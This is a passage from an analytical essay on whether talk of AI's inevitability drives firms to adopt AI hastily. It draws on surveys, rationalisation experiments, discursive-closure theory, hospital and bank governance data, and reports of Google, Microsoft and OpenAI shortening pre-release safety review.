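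Both companies published these surveys alongside claims that firms have no real choice. IBM's vice chairman, Gary Cohn, wrote that leaders who aren't using AI and their own data are "making a conscious business decision not to compete". ChannelDrive's *CEOs Embrace AI, But Knowledge Gaps Threaten Strategic Decisions* reported a prediction that Cisco's chief product officer, Jeetu Patel, made with the 2025 survey: eventually there would be only AI companies and "those that are irrelevant". Cisco's *CEOs Embrace AI But Knowledge Gaps Threaten Strategic Decisions and Growth* (2025) described how chief executives planned to "turn fear into progress", partly by upgrading infrastructure and security. Waiting may feel risky to a director simply because they have read that 69% of chief executives believe AI is mandatory.

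In Brejlová's *Strach, prestiž, FOMO*, David Strejc, whose Czech company Apertia introduces AI into other firms, describes the same pressure. He guesses that perhaps one in five AI investments is meaningful and says that firms often make the other four because competitors have AI. He compares AI to an item that managers have to tick off in a presentation to the supervisory board. His estimate is based on one company's experience, and he benefits if firms conclude that they need expert help. But he sees clients before they buy, and he says that when he asks what the AI should achieve, they either fall silent or answer "efficiency".

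### How adoption comes to look larger than it is

If approval depends on appearing to use AI, firms have a reason to exaggerate their use of it. Elsayed (2026), in *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy*, defines AI washing as exaggerating, misrepresenting or falsely claiming AI capabilities for financial or reputational gain. A firm might relabel a rule-based workflow as "AI-powered", advertise a service as fully autonomous when people still check its work, or add a basic model that changes none of its decisions so that it can mention AI. Elsayed says the practice is growing but does not count cases, so its scale is uncertain.

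Wang's results suggest why a firm might be tempted to exaggerate, since companies gained reputation from press coverage of technologies they had not bought. Exaggeration can also mislead other firms. Suppose half of all insurers would announce an AI system regardless of their trial results, while the other half would announce one only after a successful trial. If trials are right 75% of the time, one announcement should raise another insurer's confidence in the software from 50% to 58%. An insurer that assumes every announcement followed a successful trial will raise it to 75%. It may then buy the software and honestly announce that it has, which others will count as further evidence.

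Usage targets can inflate adoption figures even when companies report them truthfully. Suppose an insurer's board wants 80% of staff to use AI every week. A claims handler who has no need for it can meet the target by asking a chatbot to reword an email. If the insurer reports 80% usage, another insurer may take this to mean that AI is settling claims. The US Census Bureau's survey would also count the insurer as a user. A target for claims settled correctly and on time would be harder to meet with trivial use of AI.

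A firm can also greatly overstate its adoption of AI by counting licences rather than regular users. Brejlová describes a worldwide survey of salespeople commissioned by the software company Pipedrive. It found that only a quarter had made AI part of their daily work, even though companies were buying it.

### Whether fear caused the purchase

Chief executives who tell IBM that they bought technology before understanding its value are admitting something unflattering, which makes their answer more believable. But it doesn't show that they would have waited if they hadn't feared falling behind. Some firms buy a system on a small scale to find out what it is worth, which can be a sensible experiment. "Falling behind" can also mean losing customers to a rival, in which case the firm is responding to ordinary competition, not imitating others or protecting its reputation.

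The randomised experiments in Europe are better evidence of cause and effect, but they did not measure how firms respond to worries about careers or investors. Firms also tend to underestimate how much others have adopted AI, which gives some reason to doubt that fear is as widespread as the vendors' surveys suggest.

Researchers could look for these motives in the pattern of purchases. If firms are in an informational cascade, many will buy AI even after their own trials disappoint, and published results will quickly change what later firms do. If managers are protecting their careers, founders who own their companies should copy others less than hired executives who may soon need another job. If companies want investors' approval, listed companies should favour uses that outsiders can see, such as customer chatbots, over equally profitable back-office uses, and privately owned companies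 should do this less.

Such comparisons would need care, because founders may be bolder than hired executives and listed companies tend to be larger. The most direct evidence would be the trial results that firms had when they decided. An insurer that felt afraid and bought a system after a good trial may have made the same choice without the fear. If it bought after a bad trial, while similar insurers that knew less about their peers declined, imitation would be a much more likely explanation.

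## How certainty about the future changes judgement inside organisations

When directors want an AI system, colleagues may object, and calling AI adoption inevitable could weaken those objections. Some colleagues may come to see AI more favourably because it seems certain to arrive, an effect psychologists call rationalisation. Others may keep their doubts but have no chance to raise them, because the meeting is about how to adopt AI rather than whether to. Psychologists have tested rationalisation in experiments, mostly on laws and elections. The evidence on how talk of necessity changes an agenda comes from case studies of companies' public statements.

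### Sweet lemons and sour grapes

People who want something to happen also tend to think it likely. Several studies since 1960 have found correlations of 0.4 to 0.5 between the two judgements. A survey showing that AI enthusiasts consider AI inevitable would therefore not show whether the enthusiasm or the sense of inevitability came first. To find out, an experimenter has to change how likely something seems and then see whether people like it more.

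*Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo* (Kay, Jimenez and Jost, 2002) describes a study carried out in the week before the American presidential election of November 2000. The researchers approached 288 people at San Francisco airport, a shopping mall and Stanford University. Each person read a forecast from an expert group with a supposedly excellent record. One version predicted that Al Gore would beat George W. Bush by 51% to 43%, another predicted that Bush would win by the same margin, and three others predicted closer results. Respondents then rated from 1 to 9 how desirable each man's presidency would be for them.

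Republicans liked Bush more when the forecast favoured him, and liked Gore more when it favoured Gore. Democrats liked Gore less as his chances fell. They liked Bush slightly more as his chances rose, but that result fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07). Kay and colleagues use "sour grapes" for liking an attractive outcome less when it becomes unlikely, and "sweet lemons" for liking an unattractive outcome more when it becomes likely. The 88 respondents who supported neither party showed no significant change, though they should have shifted too if people were just joining the winning side.

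Kay and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in the election study. For instance, people could learn from the forecast what other voters wanted, and some may have tried to impress the researcher who handed them the survey. A second experiment avoided both problems. 203 Stanford students took part anonymously and read that the university's trustees saw a 20%, 50% or 80% chance of a change in tuition fees. As the chance rose, students found a very large increase less undesirable and a very large cut more desirable. When the change was very small, its likelihood made no difference.

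Kay and colleagues gave the same statements to a separate group of 183 students and asked how likely the change was. Those who read "80%" averaged 6.0 on a nine-point scale, against 4.3 for those who read "20%". Neither average indicates certainty, but even this moderate difference in belief was apparently enough to alter how students felt about a large change.

Both experiments found rationalisation only among people who had something at stake. If the same holds in an insurer considering AI for claims, the claims handlers and their managers would soften towards the system more than a director whose own work stays the same. The handlers and managers are also most likely to know where the system will fail.

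### When a restriction is certain and when it is only likely

A threat to people's freedom can have the opposite effect, called reactance, in which they value the freedom more and resist. In a 1966 experiment, people who learned they could not choose a particular record as a gift rated it as much more desirable. In *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012) proposed that people rationalise a restriction if it is certain and resist it if there is any chance of escape.

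In a first experiment, 76 undergraduates read that lower speed limits would make cities safer. One group read nothing more. Another also read that the government had decided to lower the limits and that the law would definitely take effect. A third read that the law would take effect if a majority of officials voted for it, which they probably would. Compared with the first group, students told the law was certain viewed lower limits more favourably (p = 0.04), and those told it was probable viewed them less favourably (p = 0.06). Frequent drivers accounted for both effects.

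These students may have been reasoning sensibly, since a law that is certain to pass has presumably met little opposition and so may be a good law. To test this, Laurin and colleagues ran a second experiment, in which 258 Americans read about a ban on using a mobile phone while driving. Half read that the ban was in the United States, and half that it was in India. An American could draw the same conclusion about the quality of an Indian law, but would have no need to adapt to it.

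Americans who read that their country was certain to ban phone use while driving said that such phone use mattered less to them. Those who read that the ban was very likely, with only a small chance that officials would vote it down, said that phone use mattered more. The effect was much the same when the ban had a reasonable chance of defeat. Plans for a ban in India made no significant difference. Laurin explained the pattern in the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Situations They're Stuck With*. If she can do nothing about a restriction, she said, "there's really no point in hitting my head against the wall".

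The evidence is suggestive but thin. The groups had about 25 people each in the first experiment and 32 in the second, and several of the p-values are close to 0.05. The results are also hard to reconcile with those of 2002, when an 80% chance of higher fees was enough to make students view them more favourably. Laurin and colleagues write that most research on rationalisation had concerned events that had already happened or definitely would, but neither of the 2002 experiments concerned such an event.

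The two sets of results may differ because a ban takes away something people do, whereas an election result or a higher fee does not. If so, the same AI project could produce both reactions in one firm. A claims handler who would lose the freedom to decide cases herself might resist until the purchase was final. A finance manager who expected only a change in costs might start to like the idea much earlier.

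The exact wording of a claim could matter a great deal. "Every insurer will use AI, whatever we decide" presents adoption as unavoidable. People who dislike the prospect may fight harder after hearing "most insurers will probably use AI", because that version implies that an insurer could still avoid it.

### After the change takes effect

*Inaugurating Rationalization* (Laurin, 2018) tested whether people rationalise a change more once it has happened, by surveying people shortly before and after three events. Pacific Standard's *How the Intolerable Becomes Acceptable* reports the numbers.

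Laurin surveyed San Francisco residents about a ban on selling plastic water bottles, and the 50 she surveyed after the ban were more positive about it than the 29 she surveyed before. She also studied smokers in Ontario, which banned smoking in parks and on restaurant patios. The smokers first reported where they smoked, and Laurin later asked them to recall this, 127 of them two days before the law took effect and 121 two days after. Those she asked afterwards remembered smoking less in the newly forbidden places than they had originally reported, as if the law had restricted them less. Those she asked beforehand did not change their account.

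The third study followed 621 Americans through the inauguration of Donald Trump in January 2017. In the three days afterwards, nearly twice as many people became more positive about him as became more negative. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect*, this was true even of people who had preferred another candidate or disliked his performance at the ceremony. The change seemed to depend on how real his presidency had come to feel.

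The inauguration study is the strongest of the three because it followed the same people and Laurin had registered her analysis plan in advance. None of the studies had a comparison group that did not experience the change, so other news in the same days could have contributed to the results. San Franciscans had also had a few days to discover that they could manage without bottled water, so some of their shift may have been learning rather than rationalisation. The effect also varies by subject. The Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?* notes that American support for abortion rights rose in the year after the Supreme Court's ruling in Roe v. Wade, while its decision on same-sex marriage moved opinion less.

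Laurin concludes that opinion polls overestimate how much opposition a policy will meet once it is in force. If the same holds for an AI system, staff would become more forgiving in the week of the launch, just as the system began to make mistakes on actual claims. An insurer that surveyed its claims handlers that week might mistake their goodwill for evidence that the software worked.

### Other evidence on rationalisation

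The sour-grapes effect has more independent support than the sweet-lemons effect. *Greener grass or sour grapes?* found that people who had failed at a task underestimated how happy a later success would make them, apparently to protect themselves. The result appeared repeatedly in the United States and Norway, including in two preregistered replications. The main exception was people with a strong drive to achieve, who correctly expected success to please them. Many executives presumably have such a drive, so they may be less prone to sour grapes than students are.

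In 1991, however, William and Claire McGuire asked people to list good and bad consequences of various possible events, such as higher ticket prices for major sports events, and found no sign of rationalisation. Kay and colleagues suggest that the events mattered too little to the participants. That may be right, but they proposed this explanation after the results were known.

Kay and colleagues also drew on the theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people adjust their attitudes to fit what they have done. A group of laboratories has since repeated a standard dissonance experiment without finding the expected effect. *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024) discusses what can be concluded from that result. The experiment tested how people justify their own actions, so the failed replication does not directly contradict findings about elections and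 laws that participants had not chosen, but it weakens the theoretical reason to expect those findings.

*Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025), a two-wave survey, found that people became less favourable towards AI after generative AI spread. Rationalisation alone, in which people come to like whatever seems to be coming, would have had the opposite effect. People may have rationalised a little and still ended up more critical, because they were also learning about AI's faults.

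### From whether to how

Talk of necessity can change a decision even if nobody's opinion of AI changes. Suppose an insurer has three ways to settle claims faster. One AI system would save $2 million and cost $2.4 million. A better one would save $3 million and cost $3.2 million. A redesigned claim form would save $600,000 and cost $100,000. If the directors ask only which AI system to buy, they will correctly choose the better one and lose $200,000, because the question excludes the redesigned form. If they ask whether to buy AI at all, they will choose the form and gain $500,000.

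Leonardi and Jackson explain how an option can disappear in this way. Their study of the Qwest and AOL mergers draws on six mechanisms of "discursive closure" that the communication scholar Stanley Deetz described in 1992. Deetz was writing about everyday talk among colleagues, so his mechanisms are easy to imagine in the insurer's boardroom.

The chief executive might open the meeting by saying that AI is coming to claims handling whatever the company does. Deetz calls this naturalisation, because the chief executive is describing the combined choices of suppliers, insurers and regulators as if they were natural events. A Qwest board member said of fibre optics, "We can't do anything to change it," and concluded that the company should profit from it.

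When people in an organisation believe that AI is coming anyway, they see no need to ask whether it should. A director may think that people who have lost their homes ought to be able to talk to a person, but this concern about values now sounds irrelevant. Deetz calls this neutralisation. The chief executive can also appeal to progress in general instead of defending the particular system on its merits, which Deetz calls legitimation. Qwest's executives did not have to persuade the public that new technology is good, because most people already believed it.

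If someone objects anyway, the chief executive can take the objection seriously but steer it towards things nobody in the room controls, such as global competition or the pace of innovation. Deetz calls this pacification. When critics worried that the AOL merger would reduce competition, executives readily discussed competition, but as something the digital economy was transforming. In topical avoidance, other subjects never come up. Leonardi and Jackson argue that a story about technology has no natural place for power and control, although a merger redistributes both. At the insurer, the missing subject might be who is responsible for a wrongly refused claim.

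Now that the directors are discussing an implementation plan, they will hear objections differently. A claims handler's report that the system misreads surveyors' notes on subsidence is a reason not to buy it, but the directors will treat it as a training need or a request for the supplier's next release. They may well respond carefully, but they can no longer respond by deciding not to buy the system.

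The change of question also gives more influence to the IT department, the project manager and the supplier, because they know how to install the system. The claims handlers lose influence, and so does a finance director whose main point was that the money would do more good elsewhere. Deetz's sixth mechanism, disqualification, is the exclusion of people who lack the standing to speak. In the mergers, it mostly affected lower-ranking employees, whose version of events rarely reached the newspapers. But even US West's chief executive, Sol Trujillo, declined to discuss the merger publicly in any detail.

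Leonardi (2008), in *Indeterminacy and the Discourse of Inevitability in International Technology Management*, extends the argument from mergers to the introduction of new technology in multinational companies. He argues that a technology's effect on a culture is not predetermined, but that deterministic talk makes it look settled. Powerful people can use that appearance to promote their own interests while marginalising others. This is a theoretical argument about what such talk might do, and Leonardi does not measure how often it succeeds.

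Sometimes a firm has no choice about whether to adopt a technology. If a regulator requires insurers to accept claims electronically, an insurer's board wastes its time debating whether to do so. Discussing how to adopt a technology can also lead a board to reconsider whether to adopt it, provided the directors agree in advance which test results would make them cancel. Claims that adoption is inevitable do harm when they stop a firm from considering whether to adopt a technology it could still reject.

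A director can test a claim of inevitability by asking what it implies about the firm's own choice. AOL and Time Warner's executives argued that television, computers and telephones were bound to converge, and also that convergence needed their merger. These claims conflict, because convergence that was going to happen anyway did not need the merger. Similarly, if AI is bound to spread through insurance, its spread does not depend on any one insurer buying it.

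### What happened inside Qwest

Leonardi and Jackson (2009), in *Technological Grounding*, returned to the Qwest merger to study what followed inside the company. They used nearly 150 news articles, company documents and interviews with public relations officials. Qwest's culture replaced US West's, even though Qwest dated only from 1988 and US West's customers supplied nearly all the revenue. US West was the larger company, more than a century old, with about 60,000 employees and annual revenues of more than $13 billion.

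Qwest's leaders presented this as a technical matter, arguing that fibre was faster than copper, so the company built on fibre should absorb the one built on copper. They soon closed US West's research laboratory, whose engineers had made it a leader in high-speed internet over ordinary phone lines. A Qwest spokesperson said that US West staff who neither adapted nor left voluntarily "will be asked to leave". Many left. Shortly after its first anniversary, the merged company reported a quarterly loss of $3.3 billion, the largest any Colorado company had recorded, and it cut nearly 12,800 jobs by the end of 2001.

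These events do not show that talk of inevitability caused bad decisions. The whole telecommunications sector crashed in the same period, and Qwest had bought US West, so its executives could have closed the laboratory whatever they believed about technology. Leonardi and Jackson had no record of internal meetings, so they cannot show that such talk silenced anyone.

Treating every appeal to technical necessity as a trick would also be a mistake. Leonardi and Stephen Barley (2010) later argued that scholars of technology at work had been so eager to counter determinism that they paid too little attention to the material properties of technologies and to power. Fibre carries far more data than copper, which gave Qwest a good reason to invest in fibre. It was a much weaker reason to close a laboratory whose staff knew how to get more out of the copper lines Qwest's customers still used.

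### Executives can say no

The participants in the rationalisation experiments could not veto a speed limit or choose the president alone. *When to Fire* (Wilson, Wheatley and colleagues, 2004) points out that people in that position benefit from adjusting their feelings in advance, because they will be less disappointed if the expected outcome occurs. An insurer's board, by contrast, can refuse to buy a system. If its members start to like the system because it seems certain to arrive, they may give up that choice.

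Directors may be less prone to this rationalisation than citizens because they know they can refuse their own company's project. But they cannot stop their rivals from adopting AI, so they may rationalise its spread through the industry, which may then lead them to judge their own project more favourably. No experiment has tested that second step. Directors would also have to believe that adoption is inevitable, and firms in the Italian and twelve-country experiments expected only a minority of their rivals to adopt AI.

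Employees resemble the experiments' participants more closely, because once the board has decided, a claims handler or a company lawyer is in much the same position as someone facing a law that will definitely take effect. If Laurin and colleagues are right, staff who hear that the decision is final will find fewer faults with it than staff who hear that it is likely but still open. A board that wants candid criticism would then do well to sincerely ask for it before deciding.

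Even so, people can like a project and still check it carefully. The experiments measured attitudes and, in Ontario, memories, but none counted the questions people asked or the errors they missed.

Critics may also go quiet without changing their minds. For *Risk Denial in the Age of AI*, Meier, Fragnière and Dubosson (2026) interviewed 13 people from fields such as finance, technology and public administration. Many felt powerless and saw the rise of AI as inevitable, an attitude the study calls "resigned acceptance". The sample was small and hand-picked, and the design could not show that the sense of inevitability caused the resignation. But the difference between resignation and rationalisation matters to a firm, because resigned employees may still voice their objections if asked, whereas employees who have rationalised may no longer have any.

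No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have told some people that AI adoption is inevitable, told others that it is not, and compared their attitudes. Researchers have come close from several directions:

- Nikolova and Angrisani (2025), in *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust*, gave 1,491 Americans news about advances in AI or in other fields.
- *Would I regret being different?* (2025) asked people to imagine being new at a consulting firm, where either colleagues or a superior set the norm for using AI, and measured their regret after a client disliked their work.
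- FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) reports experiments on 7,867 American adults, but the messages concerned bias in AI.

*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) found more support for AI among people who read about it as social progress than among those who read about it as a Pandora's box. Pandora's box suggests disaster as well as irreversibility, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of presenting AI as inevitable.

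*The Managerial Effects of Algorithmic Fairness Activism* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and Matz, 2020) is the closest test on managers. About 500 Americans with management experience judged whether companies should use AI for hiring and lending. Between the two cases, some read a "fatalistic" article arguing that nobody can fully rid AI of bias, others read that AI may still be less biased than people, and the rest read nothing. The fatalistic article lowered recommendations to adopt AI by 0.28 standard deviations, while the article comparing AI with people raised them by 0.19.

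The managers in this study were told that a harm was inescapable, not that adoption was, and they responded by rejecting AI. Before deciding, a third of the participants could click to see how the company's existing process treated men and women. In some of the analyses, those who had read the fatalistic article were less interested in looking. The two articles differed in much more than their fatalism, so this is only weak evidence that a sense of inevitability makes people less curious about alternatives. Among those who saw the information, it raised recommendations to use AI by about 0.65 standard deviations, because the existing process in these cases was more biased than the AI. This effect was larger than that of either article.

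Researchers could easily adapt this design to test inevitability claims. They could give managers the same business case for an AI system, with a few deliberate flaws in it, and vary only one sentence. Some managers would read that every competitor will adopt such systems regardless, some would read that most competitors probably will, and the rest would see no such sentence. The researchers could then count how many managers in each group found the flaws and how many clicked to see what the company would gain by leaving AI out.

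## Internal review before AI is deployed

Whether talk of inevitability makes deployment more careless depends on what firms check beforehand, and on what they do when a check goes badly.

### What each check is for

Suppose the insurer is considering a system that reads claims and proposes settlements. Its finance staff first prepare a business case, which states what the system should save or earn, and by when. Without one, the insurer may keep paying for a system that loses money, because nobody agreed in advance what would count as failure. The staff must also explain how saved time will turn into money. In a study by HFS Research and the cloud company Rackspace, 58% of companies reported productivity gains from AI but only 21% reported measurable revenue growth, according to EconoTimes' *HFS Survey Finds 96% of Respondents Report Significant AI Governance Gaps*. Just a third of the companies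 thought their main AI programme had met or exceeded its business case.

The insurer's lawyers and risk managers then ask whom the system could harm and which laws apply to it. If they miss a legal problem, the insurer may have to withdraw a system that works. GRC Report's *EY Finds Responsible AI Governance Is Paying Off for Business* describes a survey by the accounting and consulting firm EY in which 99% of companies reported losses from AI risks, about $4.4 million on average. Breaking AI regulations was the most common cause, at 57%. Cybersecurity Dive adds that companies with defined principles for responsible AI had 30% fewer risks. But well-run companies may be more likely both to write such principles and to avoid trouble, so it is unclear how much an assessment saves.

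Testing shows whether the system works on the insurer's own claims. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) describes widespread concern that early studies of medical AI may not reflect how it performs in practice. One remedy is for each hospital to test a tool on its own patients' data. A claims system trained mostly on car accidents could likewise misread reports of subsidence, and customers will find any such errors that the insurer misses.

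Claims handlers can point out problems that nobody thought to test for, if someone asks them. If managers don't ask staff what they need, staff may also choose tools for themselves. EY (2026) polled 500 leaders at large American technology companies, who reported that 52% of department-level AI projects had no formal approval or oversight. In the same poll, 45% said that employees' use of unauthorised AI tools had led to a confirmed or suspected leak of sensitive data in the past year.

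Monitoring after launch catches faults that earlier checks missed. OpenAI wrote in 2026 that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model will do, so developers also need close monitoring and the ability to pause or roll back. If an insurer settles 200,000 claims a year and its AI system gets 1% of them wrong, an annual audit would find the fault after 2,000 wrong decisions, and a monthly audit would find it after about 170. An insurer that monitors closely can reasonably test less where mistakes are easy to reverse, such as small overpayments, but testing less is harder to justify where a mistake could leave a family without heating in January.

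### How many firms carry out the checks

The best figures on testing come from American hospitals. Everson and colleagues analysed a 2024 survey of 2,174 of them, weighted to represent hospitals nationally. Among those using predictive AI, which estimates such things as a patient's risk of deteriorating, 66% had tested most or all of their models for accuracy on their own data, 53% had tested them for bias, and 53% monitored them after launch. Researchers at the University of Minnesota had found lower rates of testing in 2023, of 61% for accuracy and 44% for bias. The two studies may have counted slightly differently, but comparing them gives no sign that hospitals tested less as they adopted more.

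Everson and colleagues also compared these checks with the hospitals' use of generative AI:

| Checks made on most or all predictive models | Share of hospitals | Already used generative AI | Planned to within a year | Later, no plans or unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 28% | 19% | 52% |
| One | 10% | 61% | 18% | 21% |
| Two | 11% | 55% | 21% | 24% |
| All three | 47% | 40% | 40% | 20% |

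Hospitals that did none of the checks were the least likely to be using generative AI or planning to use it soon. Careful evaluation therefore tends to accompany adoption, perhaps because both require money and skilled staff. But hospitals that did all three checks were less likely to have started already than those that did one or two, which suggests that the most careful hospitals took slightly longer. A hospital chain may decide for all its members at once, so these figures may reflect fewer separate decisions than the number of hospitals.

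Hospitals that adopted AI without much checking are a concern. The figures imply that nearly a quarter of hospitals already using generative AI alongside predictive models had made none of the three checks on most of their predictive models.

Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) report in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, more than double the 2024 rate. They think this pace probably makes it harder to develop effective governance. However, the 77% includes tools that work outside the electronic health record, which the 2024 question left out. On the narrower definition, use rose from 32% to 61%. The hospitals' plans had implied about 56%, so as a group they adopted generative AI at roughly the pace they had intended.

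British financial firms also answered an official survey in 2024, and 75% were already using AI, according to the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). Lewis Silkin's *FCA and Bank of England release insights on use of AI* (2024) reports that 84% had a person accountable for their AI framework and that over half had at least nine governance measures. The firms had a reason to look careful because they were answering their own regulators, and a long list of measures does not show that anyone used them to stop a project. The Bank planned to repeat the survey in 2026, according to JD Supra's *BoE and PRA Response On AI In Financial Services*.

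Most figures for other industries come from companies and organisations with something to sell. EY surveyed executives in 21 countries (EY, 2025) and published a survey of senior AI executives in September 2026 (EY, 2026). *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey* (Neely, 2026) gives details of the September results. The consultancy Grant Thornton surveyed American business leaders. *Businesses boost AI spending as governance lags behind* (Bacudo, 2026) reports a survey by a business conference.

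| Who answered | What they said | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 202 decision-makers at US public companies worth over $1 billion, 2026 | The company has a formal AI governance policy | 98% | Neely |
| The same survey | The company bypassed governance at some point to meet a deployment deadline | 47% | Neely |
| 185 business transformation leaders, 2026 | The organisation has an AI governance policy | 46% | Bacudo |
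| 500 leaders at US technology companies with at least 5,000 employees, early 2026 | The company prioritises speed to market over exhaustive vetting | 85% | EY |
| Nearly 1,000 US business leaders, early 2026 | They lack full confidence of passing an independent AI governance audit within 90 days | 78% | Grant Thornton |
| 975 senior executives in 21 countries, spring 2025 | The company has protocols for every part of EY's own responsible AI framework | A third | EY |

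The share of firms with a policy is 98% in one survey and 46% in another, probably because large public companies have more lawyers and rules to follow. Some of the survey questions may also overstate how careless firms are. EY's 85% comes from a question with two options, either speed to market while managing risks as the technology evolves, or "exhaustive pre-launch vetting and total regulatory alignment". A company that tests thoroughly, but not exhaustively, would have to pick the first. Similarly, leaders who lack full confidence that they would pass an audit may still be fairly confident.

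The finding that 47% of companies bypassed governance is the most relevant to the hypothesis, because it is about what they did. *AI leaders fear rapid tech deployment is encouraging staff to bypass governance* (Gonzalez, 2026) says the motive was to deploy AI faster. But a company that skipped one form for one chatbot would count the same as a company that routinely launched untested systems.

### Google and Microsoft in 2023

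OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by December Google's leaders had declared a competitive "code red". *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg report carried by Insurance Journal, draws on internal documents and accounts from 18 current and former workers. Google scored its products on several measures of readiness for release. Jen Gennai, who led AI governance, told her reviewers that products still needed 100% on child safety, but that 80% or 85% might be enough on fairness, rather than 99%. Employees said Google's leaders also thought the public might forgive a product's faults if the company called it an experiment.

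Google asked staff to try Bard, its planned chatbot. One called it "a pathological liar", and another wrote that its advice on landing a plane would regularly cause a crash. In February 2023 nearly 7,000 people viewed an internal message that read, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch." The next month two reviewers recommended blocking the release. People familiar with the process told *The New York Times* that Gennai deleted this recommendation and played down the risks. Google opened Bard to some users on 21 March. *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, Communications Today's reprint of the *Times* report, draws on the newspaper's interviews with 15 current and former employees of the two companies.

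Gennai disputed this account. She said she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added risks to the document, and that a group of senior leaders then approved a limited launch. She added that continued training, guardrails and disclaimers made Bard safer, and some employees thought it safer than competing chatbots. Google said it had released Bard only as a limited experiment because of its internal debates. But Gennai also said that reviewers were not supposed to say whether an experiment should go ahead, so even on her account their job was only to list the risks of launching Bard.

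Google had been more cautious before it had a popular rival. It announced a similar chatbot, Meena, in 2020 but judged it too risky to release, according to three people who knew of the process. Competition may not fully explain the change, since Google had three more years to improve its technology before launching Bard. But its top lawyer, Kent Walker, told the executives who reviewed advanced technology that releasing AI was now the company's priority. In Gennai's recorded retelling, Walker's message was, "What are your concerns? Let's get in line."

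Microsoft launched its Bing chatbot about six weeks before Bard. Fortune (2023) reported that an executive, John Montgomery, had told staff that the pressure from the company's leaders to get new models to customers quickly was "very, very high". Another executive, Sam Schillace, wrote in an email that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that moment about things Microsoft could fix later. He argued that the first company to introduce a product wins in the long term, and that the difference is sometimes a matter of weeks. Microsoft broke up one of its largest technology ethics teams that autumn and laid off the remaining members in March. Natasha Crampton, its chief responsible AI officer, replied that hundreds of employees still worked on ethics and that experts from across the company had worked on Bing.

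Schillace's forecast has held up poorly. Google started later and still competes with Microsoft through Gemini, the renamed Bard. Moving quickly also hurt Google's parent company, Alphabet. *A robot's $100 billion error* (Bove, 2023) reports that Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value in February 2023 after Bard made a mistake in its first advertisement. Investors may also have been worried about Microsoft, so the mistake may not explain the whole fall.

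Employees who object to a launch have more reason to talk to reporters than those who are content, and the two newspapers may have interviewed some of the same people. The email, the recording and the documents are therefore better evidence than the number of interviews. Some of the pressure came from employees as well as executives. At Meta, employees circulated memos urging the company to approve AI faster, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023).

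### OpenAI in 2025

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. The newspaper's sources were eight people who worked for OpenAI or tested its models from outside, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025). Testers had six months for GPT-4 but only days for a newer model, o3, and sources said that OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. One tester quoted in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* called the change reckless and said, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less." These articles all rely on the *Financial Times* report, so they are a single piece of evidence.

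Johannes Heidecke, who led OpenAI's safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also pointed to automated tests, which can do in hours what once took people weeks. But according to TechBriefly, testers discovered some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities only two months into their work. Testing that lasts only days could miss such capabilities unless automation finds them sooner.

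Critics also objected to which models OpenAI tested. It had sometimes evaluated intermediate versions of a model instead of the version it released, which a former technical employee called bad practice. OpenAI replied that the versions were nearly identical. The company had also promised to have experts retrain its models to see how far someone could misuse them, for example to develop biological weapons. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had done this only with older, less capable models.

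OpenAI has since shown that it can hold a model back. In 2026 it waited until it had built new tests and added monitoring before restoring limited internal access to a model designed to work for long periods.

Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were reviewing technology they sell to others. An insurer that buys an AI system relies partly on its supplier's tests, so it needs to test more if competition leads the supplier to test less. If the insurer also hurries, its customers may encounter faults that neither company found.

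### Where review has held

The high adoption of AI by hospitals and banks suggests that firms do not have to abandon review to adopt it. In 2025, 81% of American hospitals used some form of AI, and three quarters of British financial firms did so in 2024. By comparison, 19.8% of all American firms reported using AI in April 2026. Hospitals and banks may have adopted AI more because they tend to be large and have plenty of data, but heavy regulation evidently did not prevent them from doing so.

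Some hospitals save time by matching the review to the risk. Becker's Hospital Review's *The AI and data rules CIOs won’t leave behind in 2026* describes one approach, in which applications from known and trusted vendors get "a timely and efficient review" and higher-risk tools get a comprehensive evaluation. An insurer could likewise approve a meeting summariser in a day and spend four months reviewing a system that refuses claims. But a trusted vendor can also sell a dangerous product, so the insurer would have to classify systems by what they do as well as by who made them.

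Outside bodies can also make review harder to skip. In June 2026, the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, launched a certification for the responsible use of AI (HIT Consultant, 2026). In a survey by the American Medical Association, 88% of respondents called robust safety validation critical to wider adoption. If a hospital cuts testing to introduce AI sooner, its doctors may therefore not want to use it.

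Reviews change decisions when firms carry them out. Neely reports that in EY's September survey, 92% of organisations that put AI through a formal assurance review found problems and changed deployment decisions as a result. EY sells such reviews, and a changed decision may mean a short delay rather than a cancellation. EconoTimes' *AI Governance Reviews Slow Projects as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace* reports that 96% of respondents to a survey by OneTrust, which sells governance software, said governance requirements had slowed or complicated at least one AI project. Some delay is probably unavoidable if reviews are finding problems.

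A review also needs someone with the power to act on it. Half of the technology leaders in EY's early 2026 poll said their heads of AI governance or ethics could independently halt an important project that failed safety or ethical standards. Another 42% said halting it would require the board or chief executive. If the chief executive has already told investors the system is coming, the second arrangement offers much less protection.

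### Belief, deadlines and expertise

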